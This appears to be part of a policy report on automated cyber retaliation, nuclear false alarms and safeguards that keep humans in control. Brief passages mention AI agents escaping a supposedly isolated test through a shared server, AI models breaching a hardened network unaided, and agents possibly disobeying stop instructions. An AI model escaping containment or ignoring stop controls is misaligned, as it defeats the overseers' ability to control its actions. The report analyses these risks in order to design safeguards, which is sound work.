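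The pause might have helped less if bad news had caused the fall. A committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after a major news event, according to *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* in the trade publication FOW.

The pause also covered only one market. Prices of many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover, partly because of stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share when its price drops to a set level. Each sale could push the price low enough to set off another. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 prices. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. Similarly, a pause in an exchange of cyberattacks might not stop military forces that had already begun reacting to them.

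The crash did not require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. Together, they and the slower intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Analysts still disagree about how much the fund's program pushed prices down. The data company Nanex argues that the program never sold at the price buyers were already offering, while another study found that about half of its orders did so.

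### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, malfunctioning software at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The company lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

A technician had installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. On that server, a setting meant to turn on the new software turned on an old function instead. The function used to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but a change in 2005 had disconnected its counter. Another part of the system registered that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the server, which kept sending more.

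Staff had chances to catch the error. Knight's computers sent them 97 emails mentioning it before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw a huge position building up as soon as trading began, but they had no automatic limit to stop it and no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. They tried removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which turned on the old function there too.

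Staff at Knight Capital could intervene in its automatic trading, but for 45 minutes this made little difference. The episode was mainly one company's failure rather than a cycle of systems reacting to each other, but Knight's trades moved prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

Knight also had an earlier warning much like NORAD's. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened. The SEC criticised Knight for making changes that would prevent only that exact problem from recurring. Scott Sagan criticised the military's response to its false alarms in much the same way.

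### Why a conflict might go differently

When a share becomes absurdly cheap, people can make money by buying it, which pushes the price back up. A country that sees its rival mobilising has no similar incentive to demobilise. Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone and cancel some mistaken trades afterwards, whereas no authority can pause two hostile militaries or reverse an explosion.

Unlike traders, who do not usually set out to destroy each other, an enemy may try to set off the other side's automatic responses or hide the information that would show a response was unnecessary.

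But markets are in some ways more prone to runaway reactions. Trading programs interact thousands of times a second, all day, while opposing militaries rarely attack each other. Most military steps also cost enough that governments have reason to avoid them. The two market failures are strong evidence that ordinary automatic rules can combine to cause unintended harm, but they do not help much in estimating how often this would happen between armed forces.

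### From a cyber counterstrike to a missile alarm

A cyber exchange could cause a nuclear false alarm if the two sides' programs damaged networks that also carry missile warnings. The nuclear specialist James Acton argues that in a war between the United States and either China or Russia, both sides would have strong reasons to attack communications that serve both nuclear and non-nuclear forces. They might want only to weaken the non-nuclear forces. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, which discusses his argument, calls this overlap between nuclear and non-nuclear systems "entanglement".

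Suppose an intruder attacks country A's air defences through a military router in country B. A's software retaliates by disabling the router, which also carries data from one of B's early warning radars. B's officers lose the radar picture. They know that a cyberattack is under way, and an attacker planning a missile strike would want to blind them first. If B follows a rule like NORAD's, which in a crisis could treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, A's retaliation has helped to produce a missile warning.

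Corrupted data could be worse than missing data. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that cyberattacks that exploit officers' trust in their data are the most likely to cause escalation. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater worried that an enemy might feed false data into the American system to confuse it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that training operators to expect this could seriously affect their judgement. An officer who has learned to suspect sabotage may mistake a chip failure for the start of a war.

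Separating nuclear networks from ordinary ones would make accidental damage less likely, but it would also show an attacker more clearly which network to hit in a deliberate first strike. No cyber operation is publicly known to have caused a nuclear false alarm, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* states that much writing on the subject rests on unfounded assumptions.

### Would a fast cyber exchange lead to war?

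The strongest reason to doubt that automatic systems could turn a cyber exchange into a physical war within seconds is that most military force has to travel. Ships take days to arrive and long-range missiles take about half an hour, however quickly a computer gives the order. A country with weapons that can survive an attack also gains little by retaliating before the incoming missiles land. People therefore have time to intervene before a cyber exchange becomes a war fought with physical weapons. This argument is weaker for drones already facing each other at short range, and for jamming and lasers, which take effect almost at once.

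The record of cyber conflict is also fairly reassuring. Studies of past operations, war games and surveys have found no link between cyber operations and more violent crises. Researchers suggest that cyberattacks usually do limited physical damage and provoke less anger than bombs. Access to an enemy's network is hard to get and keep, so an automatic exchange might run out of prepared attacks. In the numerical example, *r* would then fall with each round.

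Both kinds of evidence are limited as guides to automatic retaliation. In nearly all of the past cases, people decided whether to respond, often after days or months, so the calm record may partly reflect a delay that automation would remove. The shortage of prepared attacks may not last, because AI models have now broken into a hardened test network without human help.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that no Cold War proxy war turned into a direct war between the great powers partly because those powers could communicate directly and had hours to make decisions. They expect AI to shorten that time, though they accept that it could also improve crisis management. Their explanation is reasonable but hard to test, because there is no proxy war that did escalate to compare with the others.

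If a cyber exchange contributed to a war, it would probably do so by influencing leaders' decisions. Leaders might learn that hundreds of attacks had crossed their networks in a minute, with no quick way to tell which were replies to their own software. They would have time to decide, but their own system's mistake would have produced some of the evidence before them.

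## Which safeguards can be kept at machine speed?

A system that reacts within seconds can keep most of the conditions that let people catch nuclear false alarms, as long as its instant reactions stay inside its owner's network. Software can disconnect a laptop at night without asking anyone, because a person can reconnect it in the morning. Actions that affect another organisation's computers can usually wait for a person's decision, because the delay does little harm once the defender has shut the intruder out. Defenders already use most parts of this design, but there seems to be no public account of a system that combined them all and then faced a serious false alarm.

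### Building the seven conditions into software

A defender can get independent evidence by requiring two signs of an intrusion that arrive by separate routes, such as a report from a program on the laptop and a record from a device that monitors the network. An intruder who controls the laptop can falsify its report but not the network record. However, requiring both signs means missing more attacks. If each sensor catches 90 per cent of intrusions and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless events, and the two are independent, requiring both cuts false alarms to 1 in a million but lowers detection to 81 per cent. It therefore makes sense to let one sensor trigger a mild step and to require both for a disruptive one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted a similar rule in June 1980, when they told commanders not to move forces on a computer's warning alone.

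Time to check is the condition that speed threatens most. Containment creates some time, and designers can add an enforced pause before any larger step. A five-second pause was enough in the flash crash of 2010 because trading programs could respond in that time, but an engineer who has to wake up, read the records and phone a colleague may need 20 minutes. During the pause, the intruder can still do anything that containment has not blocked.

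Analysts learn what a real attack looks like by seeing many alarms, including false ones. Network defenders could copy a method used in airports, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then immediately tells the screener that the weapon wasn't real. This takes up staff time, but it keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. It also puts false data into a live system, which is how the NORAD alarm of November 1979 began. On a computer network, a planted alarm should therefore reach the analyst's screen but never the software that disconnects computers.

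Analysts also need the raw data. Falcone and colleagues imagine a US Space Force sergeant in 2028 whose improved warning system reports a missile but no longer shows him the raw sensor data. He used to resolve false alarms by checking that data, and now he can only wonder whether the machine is wrong.

Other tests belong on separate equipment. NORAD got a separate test facility only after the false alarms, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test through a single shared software server. Engineers can reduce this risk with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, though it makes tests slower and less realistic. They can also write down in advance what each test may do. Written limits might have prompted OpenAI's staff to stop the scanning they traced to a test in June 2026.

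A separate judge is expensive because someone has to be available at all hours. The American and Japanese programmes for disabling outside computers generally use one anyway. A company could use an engineer from outside its security team. A second copy of the same AI model would be much cheaper but would probably make the same mistakes as the first.

Network engineers already have a good way to make a first step reversible. On Juniper Networks routers, an engineer can enter a change that the router undoes after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms it. An engineer who is cut off by the change cannot confirm it, so the old settings return. Many security products that isolate a computer keep one connection open to the defender's control console, which McAfee's customers lacked after the faulty update of 2010. But an intruder could attack the open connection, and an automatic undo would let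 a real intruder back in. The default should depend on whether it is worse to reconnect a system by mistake or to keep it offline by mistake. An office laptop can stay disconnected until someone decides otherwise, while a hospital's patient records might come back after ten minutes unless someone confirms that they should stay offline.

A reversible step can still cause an emergency if software takes it everywhere at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. The company now releases such updates in stages. Automatic containment could be limited similarly, for example by letting software isolate ten computers before needing a person's approval, although a fast worm could spread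 further while the software waited.

Freedom to call an alarm false is easy to write into a procedure but harder to establish in practice. The person on duty needs a control that stops all of the software and protection from punishment for an honest mistake. Knight Capital's staff had no procedure for disconnecting their trading system, and Petrov was reprimanded over his logbook after he called an alarm false. People with this freedom will occasionally dismiss a real attack. With AI agents, equipment that the agents cannot change should also enforce the stop control and the ban on touching outside computers, since the agents may not follow an instruction.

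The cyber equivalent of forces that survive waiting is a backup that an intruder cannot reach. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya wiped much of the network of the shipping company Maersk, including every copy but one of the system that controlled its logins. The last copy, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days and put its losses at up to $300 million. A copy deliberately kept offline would not depend on luck, but it would require storage and regular practice in restoring it, and it would not bring back stolen secrets. AI may make it harder for nuclear forces to survive waiting. Shanahan warns that a state could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if an adversary used AI to find its submarines and mobile missiles.

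### One intrusion, from alert to decision

Suppose a hospital has built these safeguards and an intruder gets into its billing office at night. The times are invented but plausible.

| Time | What happens | What a person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | A program on a billing clerk's laptop copies stored passwords | Nothing yet, as nobody has seen the alert |
| 02:10:02 | Software isolates the laptop and locks the clerk's account | An engineer can undo both |
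| 02:10:20 | A separate network recorder detects a stolen administrator's password in use on a file server | An engineer can compare the two records |
| 02:10:22 | With two kinds of evidence, software isolates the file server and eight office computers, which brings it to its limit of ten | An engineer can reconnect them |
| 02:10:30 | The rules call for isolating 30 more computers and the patient records server, so the software stops and telephones an engineer | Everything further, because the software needs approval |
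| 02:20 | The engineer has read the original records and asks the night manager about tests and repairs | Either of them can call the alarm false |
| 02:30 | They isolate the 30 computers and give the wards a protected copy of the patient records | They can refuse, or choose a smaller step |
| 02:50 | The engineer traces the intruder's traffic to a dental practice's server and blocks it | The engineer can remove the block |
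| 09:00 | The hospital sends its evidence to the police and the company hosting the server | The police and the host can check before acting |

The only steps that nobody could prevent took 20 seconds, and an engineer could undo all of them. If the alarm was false, the hospital lost the use of ten office computers in the middle of the night. If it was real, another 30 computers were exposed for about 20 minutes. The hospital might lose some of those 30 to a fast intruder, though an average one might not reach them in that time. Raising the limit to 40 would protect them from a fast intruder, but every false alarm would then take 40 computers out of use instead of ten.

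If the engineer doesn't answer, the software calls someone else and the limit stays in place. Perimeter treated lost contact as a reason to transfer launch authority. That would be a bad rule here, because an intruder may be blocking the calls. A program that retaliated automatically at 02:10:22 would have damaged the dental practice's server and perhaps destroyed the evidence on it.

### When a person approves everything

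An approval adds no protection if the engineer always gives it. The experiments on automation bias make this a serious objection, and a heavy workload makes the problem worse. If software requests 200 approvals in an eight-hour shift, the engineer has an average of 2.4 minutes for each, even without breaks.

The hospital's design helps because software handles the small, reversible steps and refers only the few that exceed a limit to the engineer. The hospital can also test whether the engineer catches bad requests by planting some that ought to be refused. If the engineer approves 20 out of 20, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that such checks catch fewer than 14 per cent of bad requests. It should then treat the system as automatic and tighten its limits. Asking engineers to judge the evidence before they see the software's recommendation might also help, since bad machine advice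 swayed many people in Tao's experiment.

None of these safeguards makes human approval a real check when it has to come within seconds. A Patriot operator who has one minute to decide and sees a target labeled as a missile will usually accept the label. It is more honest to call such a system automatic and restrict what it can hit.

### When waiting lets the attack succeed

Some cyberattacks do their damage before a person could approve a response. NotPetya reportedly took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. Attacks this fast are a good reason to let software contain an intruder without waiting for approval, but they do little to justify automatic retaliation, because even an immediate counterattack would not have restored the bank's computers.

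The objection is strongest for nuclear weapons, where a president who waits may be killed or lose contact with his forces. "Decide under attack", the proposal that Falcone and colleagues defended in 2023, is meant to answer it. The president gives a delayed order to retaliate, which he can cancel but which stands if he is killed. He also chooses which forces take part. He might ready the submarines and silo missiles but keep the bombers on the ground, to avoid escalating over a possible false alarm. He can use the delay to find out where the missile came from, and then reduce the strike instead of cancelling it. Falcone and colleagues think this would also discourage an adversary from combining a real strike with a cyberattack meant to confuse the president, because confusion would no longer prevent retaliation.

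The proposal does reduce the pressure to launch at once, but it also changes what happens when communications fail. Under an ordinary launch decision, silence means no launch, whereas under a delayed order it means war. The formula for acting on a warning shows how much depends on the cancellation. Let *q* be the chance that a cancellation fails to get through. The expected cost of giving the order on a false alarm is then *q* × F instead of F, and the threshold becomes:

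p* = qF / (qF + D)

Suppose a mistaken launch is 100 times as harmful as waiting during a real attack. Launching at once is then worthwhile only above 99 per cent confidence that the attack is real. The delayed order is worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence if 1 cancellation in 100 fails, and above 9 per cent if 1 in 1,000 fails. In the earlier example of two sensors with some shared faults, a warning in ordinary times was 8.8 per cent likely to be real, so even the better cancellation system would not quite justify the delayed order.

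A cancellation should get through if a faulty chip caused the warning, because the communications would be undamaged. That is less certain if an adversary forged the warning or a cyber exchange has already damaged military networks.

Falcone and colleagues are vague about what would release the strike. They describe a delay until there is better evidence, "such as additional sensor correlation or confirmation of weapons impact". But additional sensors might share the original fault. If the forces could fire only after confirmed nuclear explosions on American territory, a false alarm could not start a war by itself, even if every attempt to cancel the strike failed. This requirement would make the proposal much safer and bring it close to the Soviet preliminary command.

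The idea should not be copied for hacking back, because damage to a network does not confirm who caused it, whereas a nuclear explosion confirms that the attack is real. A delayed counterattack that nobody cancelled could still hit the dental practice.

### What governments have promised

Governments have made several promises about human control of nuclear weapons, but very few about cyber weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects this statement and others.

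| Country | Promise |
|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use (May 2026) |
| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions (joint paper with the United States, 2022) |
| China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (with the United States, 2024) |
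| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons (2026) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Support for human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (undated reply to a 2024 UN resolution) |

The association lists no such promise from Israel or North Korea. It also found no agreed definitions and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle. Russia objects to phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them clearly.

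The word "informing" matters most for false alarms, because a promise that covered only the final decision would let an AI system assess the warning alone, as long as a president then gave the order. American law is narrower still. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions. A crew turning its keys would satisfy that principle even if the president had acted on a false warning.

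Shanahan describes the international consensus as one of principle rather than practice. The State Department drafted a declaration on military AI that included human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons. As a more practical rule, he suggests requiring officials who prepare nuclear options to disclose any use of generative AI. This would help a leader notice when several reports relied on the same model.

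The United Nations has had less success with the nuclear powers. The General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect. It passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear weapons state opposed it or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

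The United States voted against the resolution in committee, as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. It said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime". Six months later it repeated its promise to keep a human in the loop, so it seems to object more to international rules than to human control.

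UN members met in Geneva in June 2026 under the broader resolution. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) calls the meeting the first of its kind under UN auspices. Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, though Russian opposition had weakened that commitment, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026) reports that on 4 December, at a conference boycotted by all nine nuclear-armed states, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on those states to keep their nuclear weapons under human control.

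The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, so it contains no comparable promise for cyber weapons, but this may change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether a new version exists and, if so, whether it keeps the exclusion.

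### Messages between rivals

Rivals can also agree to warn each other about mistakes. In the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, in a way that could risk nuclear war. The agreement is relevant to cyberattacks because it includes interference.

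A September 1976 protocol, attached to *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (published by the National Security Archive), covered how to use these notifications. It took effect in March 1977 and may have stayed entirely secret until 2013, according to the archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Despite the agreements, Brezhnev complained about the November 1979 alarm.

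In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange messages around the clock. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, argue that the centres have been useful, though they admit the contribution is hard to measure. Much of the value may come from routine use, because staff who exchange messages every week are less likely to mishandle one in a crisis.

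In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended the system to cyber incidents. The two countries could now use the centres to send urgent questions about an apparent attack, technical teams would share information about malicious software, and senior security officials got a direct telephone line. The Obama administration used the centres in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. That message concerned real intrusions, so we can learn little from it about how well the centres would clear up a false alarm.

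A message helps only if it reaches the people watching the screens, which Norway's letter about its 1995 rocket apparently never did. The recipient also has to believe it, and a government planning an attack would have good reason to call its preparations a computer error. Even a trusted message takes minutes to write, send and read, so it cannot interrupt 13 automatic replies in 13 seconds unless the software on both sides has already paused to wait for a person.
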